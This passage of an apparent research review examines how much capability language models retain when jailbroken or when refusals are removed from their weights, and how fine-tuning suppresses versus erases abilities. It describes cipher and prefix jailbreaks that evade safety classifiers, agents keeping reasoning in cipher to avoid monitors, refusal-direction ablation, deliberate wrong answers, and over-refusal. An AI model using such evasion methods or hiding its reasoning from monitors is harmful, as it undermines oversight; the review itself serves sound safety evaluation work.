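Souly and colleagues had considered having a second model rewrite the request one of the few jailbreak methods that really work, while Nikolić and colleagues found that it reduced the model's ability the most. Both findings can be right, because Souly and colleagues scored how specific and convincing the replies were, and a specific, convincing reply can still be wrong. Rewriting may also preserve the meaning of a request for general advice, but it could make a math problem unsolvable by changing one number. In some of their tests, Nikolić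 and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself, but it may have done so anyway.

"The Jailbreak Tax" measures how much accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken. It found no clear relation between that loss and how often a jailbreak succeeds, how large the model is or how hard the problems are.

### More capable models lose less

The largest study so far, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), reaches a different conclusion about capability. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. Nineteen hide the request in a cipher, and the other nine use role-play, injected instructions or strings of text found by automated search. Most of the 28 came from people who had tried to defeat safeguards on deployed models, rather than from academic papers.

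The five benchmarks are multiple-choice tests related to biology, and the questions themselves are harmless:

- WMDP Bio is the biology part of the WMDP benchmark.
- GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that require a lot of reasoning.
- VCT Text is the text-only part of a virology test.
- ProtocolQA is about laboratory protocols.
- CloningScenarios poses multi-step problems in molecular cloning.

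Zhu and colleagues tested the strongest model, Opus 4.6, in its ordinary setting and at maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason at length before it answers. The table compares Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort with the weakest model, Haiku 4.5. Jailbroken accuracy is the average over all 28 jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Relative loss | Opus 4.6 (max), normal | Opus 4.6 (max), jailbroken | Relative loss |
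|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text | 47.9% | 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 25% |

The relative loss has the same form as the jailbreak tax. It averages 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. The absolute loss falls from 20.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Most of Opus's loss comes from CloningScenarios, and without that benchmark its average relative loss would be about 3.5%. CloningScenarios seems to be very small, since every score without a jailbreak is a multiple of 1/33. If it has 33 questions, each one is worth about three percentage points.

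A jailbroken model can become more accurate while its loss relative to the normal model grows. On CloningScenarios, raising Opus 4.6 to maximum effort increased its jailbroken accuracy from 62.7% to 73.2%, but its normal accuracy rose more, from 75.8% to 97.0%. The relative loss therefore grew from 17% to 25%. Relative loss measures how much the jailbreak interferes with an ability, but jailbroken accuracy matters more for assessing misuse risk. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort outscored a non-jailbroken Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range Claude model, on all five benchmarks.

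Correcting for guessing on WMDP Bio raises Haiku's loss from 33% to 47%, but Opus's only from 2% to 3%. The correction is rough because a jailbroken model that gives no readable answer scores zero rather than 25%. But it suggests that the gap between weak and strong models is wider than the published averages show.

### The best of ten ways of asking

Zhu and colleagues tried ten prompting strategies with every jailbreak. Some asked for an immediate answer, some for long reasoning or self-criticism, and one told the model to decode the text first. They kept the highest score for each combination of model, benchmark and jailbreak. An attacker could also tune the prompt, so using a single strategy would have understated the models' abilities. No strategy was best in more than about a fifth of cases. The weaker models often did best when asked for an immediate answer, while the strongest did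 best when told to decode first.

Keeping only the best score somewhat overstates a model's ability, but Zhu and colleagues also chose the best strategy for the model without a jailbreak, so comparing the two scores should cancel out much of this bias.

This choice may help explain why they found an effect of capability and Nikolić and colleagues didn't. The two studies also used different kinds of jailbreak. Those in the Claude study all apply a fixed template or cipher, so no second model could garble the question. The models hardly overlap in ability either. On the WMDP biology questions, the largest Llama scored 82.8%, about the same as the weakest Claude model, Haiku 4.5, which scored 82.2%. The tax could stay high among weaker models and fall only among stronger ones. Testing several model families with the same jailbreaks would show whether it does.

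### What the comparison leaves out

The Claude study compares each jailbroken model with the same model without a jailbreak, not with the pretrained base model. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning had already reduced any ability. It also doesn't show what a refused answer would have looked like, because the questions are harmless and the models had not been trained to refuse them. If safety training had removed some dangerous knowledge, neither score would reveal it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the loss they measured would also occur on harmful requests. The study by Nikolić and colleagues is more informative on this point because its models did refuse the questions it used.

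All four researchers work at Anthropic, so they were studying their own company's models. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because the researchers withhold the full jailbreaks to avoid helping attackers. Still, a developer wouldn't obviously want this result. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to deploy, should not rely on jailbreaks making the model's answers worse. They tested only Claude, but they expect the trend to hold in other model families and call for others to check.

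### The burden of an altered prompt

In the Claude study, the same weights produced both scores, so the lower score with a jailbreak must come from how the model processes the altered prompt rather than from a lack of knowledge.

Ciphers reduce accuracy partly because a model that can't read a question can't use what it knows to answer it. Zhu and colleagues examined three models' transcripts on GPQA Diamond and found that decoding the question successfully was strongly correlated with answering it correctly (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

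Models also tended to lose more ability under jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across the 28 jailbreaks. This held separately for ciphers and for other jailbreaks. After controlling for length, Zhu and colleagues found no clear effect of how unusual the text was, measured by how poorly a model could predict it.

Jailbreaks impaired reasoning more than recall. The average relative loss across models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark requires by measuring how much better the unjailbroken models did with the best strategy than when answering immediately. The gain was 25 points on GPQA Diamond and only 1 point on WMDP Bio. The three strongest models generally lost more on benchmarks where this gain was larger. Haiku 4.5 lost a lot on every benchmark, perhaps because it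 often failed before it could start reasoning.

Five benchmarks are too few to establish this, and they differ in subject and question length. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complicated prompt competes with the problem for the model's limited capacity, and that small errors then build up over many steps, but they didn't test this explanation. They also cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that models reason badly when they have to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately, so understanding the question is only part of the difficulty.

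The least damaging jailbreaks support this account. One automated method searches for text to put before the question, leaving the question itself readable, so that the separate classifiers that screen Claude's conversations don't block it. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 2% of its accuracy under this method. On 25 harmful biology prompts, the method got past the classifiers 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Souly and colleagues had found that the jailbreaks best at getting replies tended to do the most damage, but this method is an exception. Among the strings it found, those that best evaded the classifiers also reduced accuracy no more than the others.

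Faked answers are an unlikely explanation for the losses here because the questions were harmless. They are more plausible on EvilMath, where the wording triggers a model's safety training. The strategic dishonesty study had models deliberately answer EvilMath problems wrongly and found that probes on larger models' hidden states could distinguish these answers from correct ones. A similar probe, with honest mistakes as a control, might show whether part of Claude's 26% loss came from faking.

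### Longer tasks

Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools. The 30 tasks were open-ended biology problems that required searching the web and delegating work to other agents. They used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, so refusals shouldn't explain a low score. The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine of the jailbreaks lowered that score by an average of 40%, or about 23 points. The same model lost only 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice tests.

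The loss varied widely, from 1.7% for one simple cipher to 75.6% for a jailbreak that wasn't a cipher at all. Part of the loss comes from how Zhu and colleagues ran the test. Given an encoded task, the agent would normally decode it once and then work in plain text, which a monitor could easily detect. To make the attack more realistic, they told the agent to keep its reasoning and its instructions to other agents in cipher. It complied in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. The automated method that had barely reduced performance on multiple-choice questions also reduced it much more here. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to text in the jailbreak that diverted the agent from its instructions, which an attacker could probably fix.

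The 40% figure is therefore a rough estimate for one set of adapted jailbreaks, and better-adapted jailbreaks might preserve more of the agent's performance. Someone who tested only jailbroken agents could easily underestimate what the model can do.

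## How much ability models keep when refusal is removed from the weights

A jailbroken model may answer badly because the altered prompt makes the question harder to answer. Changing the weights so that the model stops refusing avoids this, since the investigator can then ask every question in plain words. But changing the weights may damage other abilities or add new ones.

### Three models, one set of questions

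A base model becomes an aligned model when its developer trains it to refuse, and a de-aligned model when someone then removes the refusals. If refusal is a thin layer, as the thin-wrapper idea holds, the de-aligned model should match the aligned one on general ability and answer whatever the base model could answer. The invented scores below, which count a refusal as a wrong answer, show what other explanations would predict.

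| What happened | Refused questions: base | Refused questions: aligned | Refused questions: de-aligned | General benchmark: aligned, de-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training hid the ability | 60% | 5% | 60% | 70%, 70% |
| Safety training removed the ability | 60% | 5% | 10% | 70%, 70% |
| Removing the refusals damaged the model | 60% | 5% | 10% | 70%, 40% |
| Removing the refusals taught the model something new | 20% | 5% | 60% | 70%, 70% |

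An investigator needs the general benchmark to distinguish a damaged model from one that has lost the knowledge, and the base model to distinguish restored ability from new learning.

Comparing an aligned model with its base model is harder in practice, because safety training can also lower scores on questions the model doesn't refuse. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training made reasoning models refuse more but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) confirmed the loss and found that a modified training method preserved reasoning ability while achieving a similar level of safety. The loss therefore seems to depend on how a developer trains the refusals, and an aligned model that scores below its base model hasn't necessarily lost any dangerous knowledge.

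Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, tested base and chat versions of eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Without editing the weights, they also ran the chat versions with 0.1% of the MLP neurons switched off, choosing those that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests. On 100 harmful requests, the base models refused 2% to 35% of the time, the chat models 43% to 97%, and the chat models with the neurons off 5% to 34%. Switching the neurons off changed the chat models' average MMLU score by no more than one point.

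These results are consistent with refusal being a thin layer over pretrained capabilities, but the refusal rates are questionable. Herring and colleagues report two different rates for the unmodified 1-billion-parameter Llama on the same benchmark, 43% and 90%. They attribute such differences to the prompts they used to find the neurons, but that can't explain this one, because those prompts don't affect a model that hasn't been changed.

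Refusals dropped sharply in both the Qwen and Llama models, but when a language model graded the replies for quality with the StrongREJECT scoring guide, scores rose by an average of 31% for Qwen and only 6% for Llama. So the study shows that general ability survived, but not that the Llama models then answered everything their base versions could.

### One direction for refusal

The best-known evidence comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers found a single direction in the hidden states that largely controlled whether it refused. Erasing this direction made the models answer most of the harmful requests they had refused before, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to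 list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

A small edit to the weights can also make the erasure permanent. The table gives benchmark scores before and after this edit for the largest model in each family. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7%, 51.8% | 51.5%, 51.7% | 32.0%, 31.3% | 47.1%, 44.7% |
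| Yi 34B | 74.9%, 73.5% | 64.9%, 65.6% | 65.0%, 65.5% | 55.4%, 51.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0%, 63.1% | 65.4%, 65.2% | 53.0%, 54.5% | 52.8%, 51.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 71.8%, 71.5% | 91.2%, 90.8% | 61.8%, 59.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2%, 76.5% | 67.6%, 67.2% | 75.5%, 76.3% | 56.4%, 55.0% |

On the first three benchmarks, no score moved by more than 1.5 points, and the rises and falls cancel out almost exactly. TruthfulQA scores fell in all five models, by 2.1 points on average. Arditi and colleagues note that the benchmark's questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation resemble what models refuse. That may explain the drop, but the edit still changed answers to questions that aren't requests for harmful help.

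Any edit to the weights might lower accuracy slightly, so *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compared erasing the refusal direction with erasing a random one. It tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions. Erasing the refusal direction changed five models' scores by at most 0.7 percentage points. Qwen3 32B's score fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, while erasing a random direction gave 74.8%. With 1,000 questions, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

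Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are an exception. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four of them in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Erasing a refusal direction made them comply more often, but the effect was less reliable than in ordinary chat models. Erasing it also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. For example, a 20% loss would take a model that scored 80% down to 64%.

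Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. One reason may be that the decision to refuse can form during reasoning. When they held a model's chain of thought fixed, its final answers varied much less between refusing and complying. Whatever the cause, a low score from a de-aligned reasoning model is poor evidence that safety training removed an ability, because de-alignment may have lowered the score.

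### Refusal has more than one component

Later work found that a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of directions, in which any positive mixture of a few basic directions also controls refusal. It reports cones with up to five dimensions in every model tested.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refused request, including hate speech, requests too incomplete to answer, requests beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake. Two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them made a model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example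 with a moral objection or a terse expression of confusion.

Joad and colleagues report that erasing the safety direction nearly ended safety refusals but left refusal rates of about 30% to 50% for incomplete, impossible and similar requests. In a pooled test of harmful requests, erasing the same direction ended only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model, while erasing a direction averaged over all 11 categories ended 70% to 87%. The 2% to 14% figure is hard to reconcile with the report that safety refusals nearly ended, but both results suggest that refusals share a common component and also have others.

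A de-aligned model may still refuse some questions. An investigator needs to count these refusals separately from wrong answers, or the model will look less capable than it is.

### Optimism on the stock market

People who publish "uncensored" versions of open-weight models often call erasing a refusal direction "abliteration" and advertise it as changing nothing else. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, a draft preprint from July 2026, the independent researcher Fafuła tested that claim on a task that gives a model no reason to refuse.

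Fafuła compared Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B with de-aligned versions made by the same third party. Each model read analysts' briefs on 60 Warsaw stocks over 18 weeks and bet on whether each stock would rise or fall in the coming weeks. The models made each decision five times, for 21,600 bets in all, and the two original models never refused.

| Change after de-alignment | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
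|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Bets with a one-week horizon | −0.24 points | −42.0 points |

The de-aligned models were more optimistic than the originals about the same stocks, given the same evidence. Both versions of each model faced the same market, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market can't explain it. The gap also isn't simply due to worse instruction-following, since Qwen's two versions did equally well on Fafuła's checks of their replies and the de-aligned Gemma did only slightly worse than the original.

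This is evidence that the edit changes more than refusal, because the bets changed even though there were no refusals to remove. Ordinary benchmarks would probably miss the difference, because they score whether an answer is right, not which way a model leans when the evidence is unclear. The difference matters most on long tasks, where a more optimistic model might persist with a failing plan.

Qwen's confidence rose by about 11 points on a 100-point scale, while Gemma's fell by less than one. Fafuła argues that if removing refusals merely let a model express its existing views, confidence should have risen in both. A drop that small is weak evidence for the argument, even though its confidence interval excludes zero.

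Fafuła preregistered three main hypotheses, and only the one about optimism held up as registered. The prediction that low-confidence answers would drop failed because almost no model gave any below the chosen threshold. The third hypothesis was about words expressing doubt, but Fafuła finalized the word list only after the run and therefore calls that result exploratory.

The study also had no control with a random edit of the same size, so the shift might come from any disturbance to the weights rather than from removing refusal. The third party hasn't fully published its method and may have changed more than one direction. With a single task in a single language, the study shows that these two de-aligned models differ from their originals in more than refusal, but not that every such edit makes a model optimistic.

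### Separating willingness from knowledge

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared aligned and de-aligned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They measured knowledge with the WMDP questions, which models rarely refuse. To keep any remaining refusals from hiding an answer, they took whichever of the letters A to D the model considered most probable. They measured willingness on a separate set of harmful requests, and multiplied the two:

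effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The *safety gap* is how much this product rises when someone removes the safeguards. As an invented example, suppose a model scores 70% on the questions, and its compliance rate goes from 5% to 90%:

aligned: 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035

de-aligned: 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

The gap of 0.595 comes entirely from willingness, because accuracy stayed the same. If accuracy had also risen to 80%, the product of willingness and accuracy would have been 0.72, and the extra 0.09 could be new ability. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a report gives only the product.

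Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widens with model size. But the product of accuracy and compliance rate overstates what weak models can do, since a model that guesses at random and complies with 90% of requests would score 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225. The product also doesn't show whether the answers to the harmful requests were correct. Dombrowski and colleagues say they know of no benchmark that measures this, and that publishing one could be dangerous.

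### Developers' tests of their own models

Developers can go further than outsiders because they can train a model to be as dangerous as possible and keep the result private. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this with the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss before OpenAI released the open-weight model in 2025, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly 0% while scores on benchmarks such as GPQA stayed about the same. They then trained one version further on biology and another on cybersecurity.

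With three versions of a model, two subtractions separate the effects:

ability restored = helpful-only score − released model's score

ability added = specialized model's score − helpful-only score

The comparison is fair only if every version has the same tools. The biology version learned to make better use of a web browser, and the facts it looked up may not have been in its weights. Its training data also included the biology questions from WMDP, so a high WMDP score afterward would be weak evidence of what the original model knew.

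In one biology test, a model's restored willingness to answer could easily be mistaken for a new skill. The test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the approximate baseline for human experts was 20%. After the biology training, the model scored higher than the experts. The size of the jump doesn't show how much the model learned, because the starting score reflected only its refusals. Wallace and colleagues attribute the biology gains partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability, and later credit most of the gains to compliance and the browser.

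Cybersecurity was different because the original model never refused those tests, so it had no hidden ability to restore. Extra training raised its score on professional-level hacking challenges slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a long chain of steps, every version scored 0% without hints. Most failures were general ones, such as poor use of time and tools. The browser hardly helped either, and the model didn't try it 74% of the time.

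On OpenAI's own tests, the specialized models scored below its o3 model overall, and o3 was below the "High" risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers agreed the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. These results cover one 2025 model and one training effort. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and that more pretraining, for example on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have made the model more capable.

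The study also didn't compare its models with a base model, so it can't show whether safety training removed any ability that the later training failed to restore. A developer could test this by making two helpful-only models from the same base model, one trained to refuse and then to comply, like OpenAI's, and one trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse, like the helpful-only Claude in the jailbreak study. If the second did better, refusal training or its reversal would be the likely cause.

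## How long training takes to change representations

Probing, prompting and retraining each test a model at one moment, usually after fine-tuning has ended. The results may depend on how long the developer trained the model and at what learning rate. Luo and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial grammar and measured separately when the models lost a behavior and when they lost the representations behind it. The behavior disappeared early and the representations much later. Lowering the learning rate delayed both losses, but delayed the loss of representations far more.

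### A grammar with rules to delete

The grammar is the Random Hierarchy Model, which *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced as a simple stand-in for data built from nested parts. Each text starts as one symbol at the top of a tree. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of lower-level symbols, and further rules replace each of those with a pair, down to the visible tokens. Each symbol can expand into any of several pairs, called synonyms. No pair can come from two different symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the whole tree from the tokens.

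Here is an invented grammar with two levels of rules:

X → P Q or Q P

P → a b or c d

Q → b a or d c

If every symbol uses its first expansion, X becomes P Q and then "a b b a". The text "c d b a" has the same structure, because P can also become "c d". The grammar allows eight texts (2 × 2 × 2). Deleting the second expansion of each symbol leaves only "a b b a".

The grammar in the main experiment had four levels, so each text was 16 tokens long. With 24 symbols per level and six expansions per symbol, about 11 trillion texts were possible. Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps, then fine-tuned it on texts that used only three of each symbol's six expansions. That left about 340 million possible texts, or one in 32,768. The fine-tuning data contained no new expansions, and nothing penalized the removed ones. The removed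 expansions just stopped appearing, much as rude replies never appear in example conversations that a developer has chosen for their politeness.

### Three measures of forgetting

The first measure is how often the model uses deleted rules in its own texts. Luo and colleagues had it write 8,192 texts at each checkpoint, worked out the tree behind each one, and calculated the share of nodes at each level that used a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, the share was one half.

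The second test measures how similar the model's hidden states are, just before the last token, for a text and a copy in which a deleted synonym replaces one expansion. The score is close to 1 if the model still treats the two expansions as synonyms. For comparison, the test also swaps in a symbol with a different meaning, which shows how low the score falls when the model treats two inputs as unrelated.

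The third measure is how well the model predicts the last token when the earlier text uses deleted rules but the correct continuation uses only kept rules. In the small grammar, a model that still parses "c d" as P will predict "b a" next. This tests whether the model can still interpret a deleted rule, separately from whether it generates text using that rule.

### Suppression first, loss much later

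During fine-tuning, the model's use of deleted rules fell from one half to nearly zero at every level of the tree, starting at the bottom. The similarity of the hidden states stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps, then fell at about the same time at all three levels tested. Prediction from contexts with deleted rules also stayed near the best possible score until the similarity dropped.

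In the long period between the two changes, the model could still interpret the deleted rules but almost never used them when writing, and prompting did not make it use them again. Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a text, in which each node had an even chance of using a deleted rule, and let it write the second half. The continuation usually fitted the first half but used kept rules. In pretraining, one deleted rule in a text never made others more likely, so the prompt was not evidence that the model should use more of them.

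### Why higher levels take longer

The time needed to suppress a rule grew with its level ℓ and with the number k of expansions kept for each symbol:

suppression time ∝ k^(ℓ/2)

With three expansions kept, the top level should take about 5.2 times as long as the bottom one (3² / 3^½).

Luo and colleagues explain this by the size of the first fine-tuning update, which is proportional to the change in the probabilities the model has to learn. At the bottom level, a token has about six possible successors, each with probability 1/6. After the deletion, three of them have probability 1/3 and the other three have probability 0, so all six must move by 1/6. At higher levels, many chains of rules can lead to the same next token, and deleting some of them changes the overall probabilities less. With m original expansions and v symbols, the typical change is about

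√[(1/v) × (1/k^ℓ − 1/m^ℓ)]

The law above follows if suppression time is inversely proportional to this change and k is much smaller than m. Keeping half of the rules doesn't really satisfy the second condition. The full expression predicts a factor of 3.8 between the bottom and top levels instead of 5.2, although the simpler law fits the measured curves.

The derivation also assumes that the model only adjusts how it reads out fixed features, and that the gradient stays constant until the behavior changes. Both assumptions are justified only at the first level. To check this, Luo and colleagues trained a linearized version of the model, which can change its outputs only in ways that the pretrained model's gradients allow. Suppression began at the same time in both models at the bottom level, but later in the linearized model at higher levels. The real model must therefore adapt its features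 somewhat to suppress higher-level rules, even while it still treats the synonyms alike. Why the law holds at those levels is an open problem.

Learning time rises more steeply with level than suppression time. In pretraining, the time to learn a level grows as m^(ℓ+1) from the second level up, so with six expansions (m = 6) the fourth level takes 36 times as long to learn as the second, but only three times as long to suppress. Luo and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning reuses a hierarchy that pretraining had to build.

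### What a lower learning rate does

The two kinds of forgetting also depend differently on the learning rate, η. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, rescales each update so that its size is roughly η, however large or small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the steps add up. If the direction is random, most of the steps cancel, and the distance grows only with the square root of their number. After t steps, the weight has moved

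persistent gradient: d ≈ ηt, so t ≈ d/η

random noise: d ≈ η√t, so t ≈ (d/η)²

As an invented example, suppose a weight has to move by 0.01.

| Learning rate | Steps needed, persistent gradient | Steps needed, random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a persistent gradient causes suppression and noise causes the loss of representations, lowering the learning rate tenfold makes suppression take 10 times as long and representational loss 100 times as long. Luo and colleagues found this pattern across three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. The suppression curves coincided when they rescaled time by the learning rate η, and the hidden-state curves coincided when they rescaled it by η². Late in training, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values grew roughly as √t, as it should if the movement is random.

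Together, the two laws imply that a lower learning rate does less damage for the same amount of suppression. A given amount of suppression fixes ηt, so the random displacement, η√t = √(η × ηt), is proportional to the square root of the learning rate. At a tenth of the rate, the displacement is about a third as large.

This may help explain why hidden abilities so often survive in practice. Luo and colleagues mostly fine-tuned at the same learning rate they had used in pretraining, while developers often use a rate ten to a thousand times lower. If the law held over that range, representational loss would take between a hundred and a million times as many steps. This is a large extrapolation from a law measured over a tenfold range in a small network, but it agrees in direction with the counting experiments, where Jain and colleagues saw more damage at higher learning rates.

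### Testing whether noise is the cause

The slow loss has another possible explanation. Training keeps making the deleted rules less likely even after the model has stopped using them, and this pressure might eventually destroy the representations.

To test this, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped lowering a wrong token's score once that score was more than 8 units below the highest one. At that point the token is less than 1/2,900 as likely as the top choice. The use of deleted rules then settled at a small value instead of continuing to fall, but the representations deteriorated on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression does not cause the deterioration.

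The test alone doesn't establish that noise is the cause, because the remaining tokens still produce gradients that could push the weights in a consistent direction. The dependence on η² is stronger evidence for noise, because a consistent push would not produce it.

### Weight decay and a pull toward the old weights

Two common adjustments to training change the slow loss without affecting suppression. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step. The alternative is to pull each weight toward its pretrained value θ₀:

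weight decay: θ ← θ − ηλθ

pull toward pretrained weights: θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

The coefficient λ sets the strength of each adjustment. Either adjustment, acting alone, would bring the weights close to its target in about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is about 100,000 steps.

The model suppressed deleted rules equally fast under weight decay and under a pull toward the pretrained weights. A strong enough pull preserved the representations of the deleted rules for the whole run, while a weaker one only delayed their loss. Weight decay sped up the loss, because moving the weights toward zero also moves them away from their pretrained values. When the timescale of weight decay, 1/(ηλ), was shorter than the time noise needed to erase the representations, they disappeared on that timescale.

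So two models with the same outputs can differ in which pretrained representations they have kept, depending on a training setting that an outside investigator may not know. The pull must also act on the weights to have this effect. The drift penalty in preference training usually compares the model's outputs with those of the model it started from, and these experiments don't show that it would protect representations in the same way.

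### Slow relearning before the knowledge is gone

Luo and colleagues also retrained fine-tuned models on the full grammar, starting from many points in fine-tuning, and counted the steps until the deleted rules came back. As a control, they trained the same network from random weights.

After suppression but before the representations were lost, rules at the upper three levels came back much faster than the control learned them. After the loss, only rules at the top level still came back faster, and the rest took longer than in the control.

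Relearning began to slow while a probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly. Longer fine-tuning made those rules less and less likely, and retraining had to reverse that whole change. At the bottom level, the control, a network with random weights, learned the rules in so few steps that the fine-tuned models were slower from every starting point, even with their representations intact. Judging by relearning speed alone, one would have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning had removed those rules, so slow relearning is weak evidence of removal, particularly for simple skills. The retraining results come from a single run.

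### From English and French to English alone

To see whether the pattern extends beyond artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched randomly between English and French from sentence to sentence. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. Each step used about 33,000 tokens.

The model stopped writing French long before step 100. To test whether it still represented French, researchers compared its hidden states for ordinary French sentences with those for the same sentences with the middle words shuffled. A model that can no longer tell these apart has lost much of its understanding of the language. The hidden states for the two versions became much more alike only after about 100 steps. Later still, a relevant French context was barely more useful than an irrelevant one for predicting French text.

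Relearning slowed at about the same point. When bilingual training resumed from step 100, the model's predictions of French recovered almost immediately to their original level. From step 1,000 onward, recovery was much slower, nearly as slow as in a model that had learned only English. The English-only model is a good control because learning English alone already helps with French. A network with random weights took even longer to learn French.

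Fine-tuning on French alone gave similar results, as did pairing English with Turkish, which has a very different grammar. The pattern also appeared without weight decay, so weight decay doesn't explain it.

These results give less reason than the grammar experiments to expect hidden abilities to survive fine-tuning. Step 100 corresponds to only about 3.3 million tokens, and many fine-tuning runs are longer. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people, by contrast, nearly all the hidden answers were still recoverable when fine-tuning ended. How long an ability stays hidden but intact evidently varies a great deal, and an investigator can't tell from the number of steps alone whether it is still intact.

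### Larger models and other kinds of training

Luo and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on Python files that all used one indentation style or one way of formatting text, then measured what happened to the other styles. They report a similar separation only "in limited cases". Because a style is much simpler than a language, a model may also keep the discarded styles for reasons that have little to do with how fine-tuning hides an ability.

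Their grammar leaves out much of what makes language hard. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis that uses the same model, calls it minimal and proposes adding uncertainty about how the parts of a text fit together. All the main experiments used supervised training on narrower data, so they don't cover preference training or reinforcement learning.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, provide evidence from larger models that the learning rate matters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to choose the right software tools for a task. Compared with the settings that gave the best task score, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more on a set of older abilities. However, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that a fixed small rate severely reduced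 performance on the new task in its experiments. Whether a low rate is enough probably depends on the task and on how many steps the developer can run.

Joshi and colleagues measured only outputs, so the abilities that seemed lost at the higher learning rate might just have been suppressed. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) also examined hidden states. They fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion parameters, on conversations. At the same fine-tuning loss, models trained at higher learning rates had lost more general ability, and their hidden states had rotated further from the base model's.

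They explain this by comparing how a longer step affects the loss and the rotation. As an invented example, suppose a small step lowers the loss by 1 and rotates the hidden states by 1 degree. A step twice as long rotates them by 2 degrees but lowers the loss by only 1.6, because the loss curve flattens out. Lowering the loss by 8 then takes either eight small steps, which rotate the hidden states by 8 degrees in total, or five long steps, which rotate them by 10.

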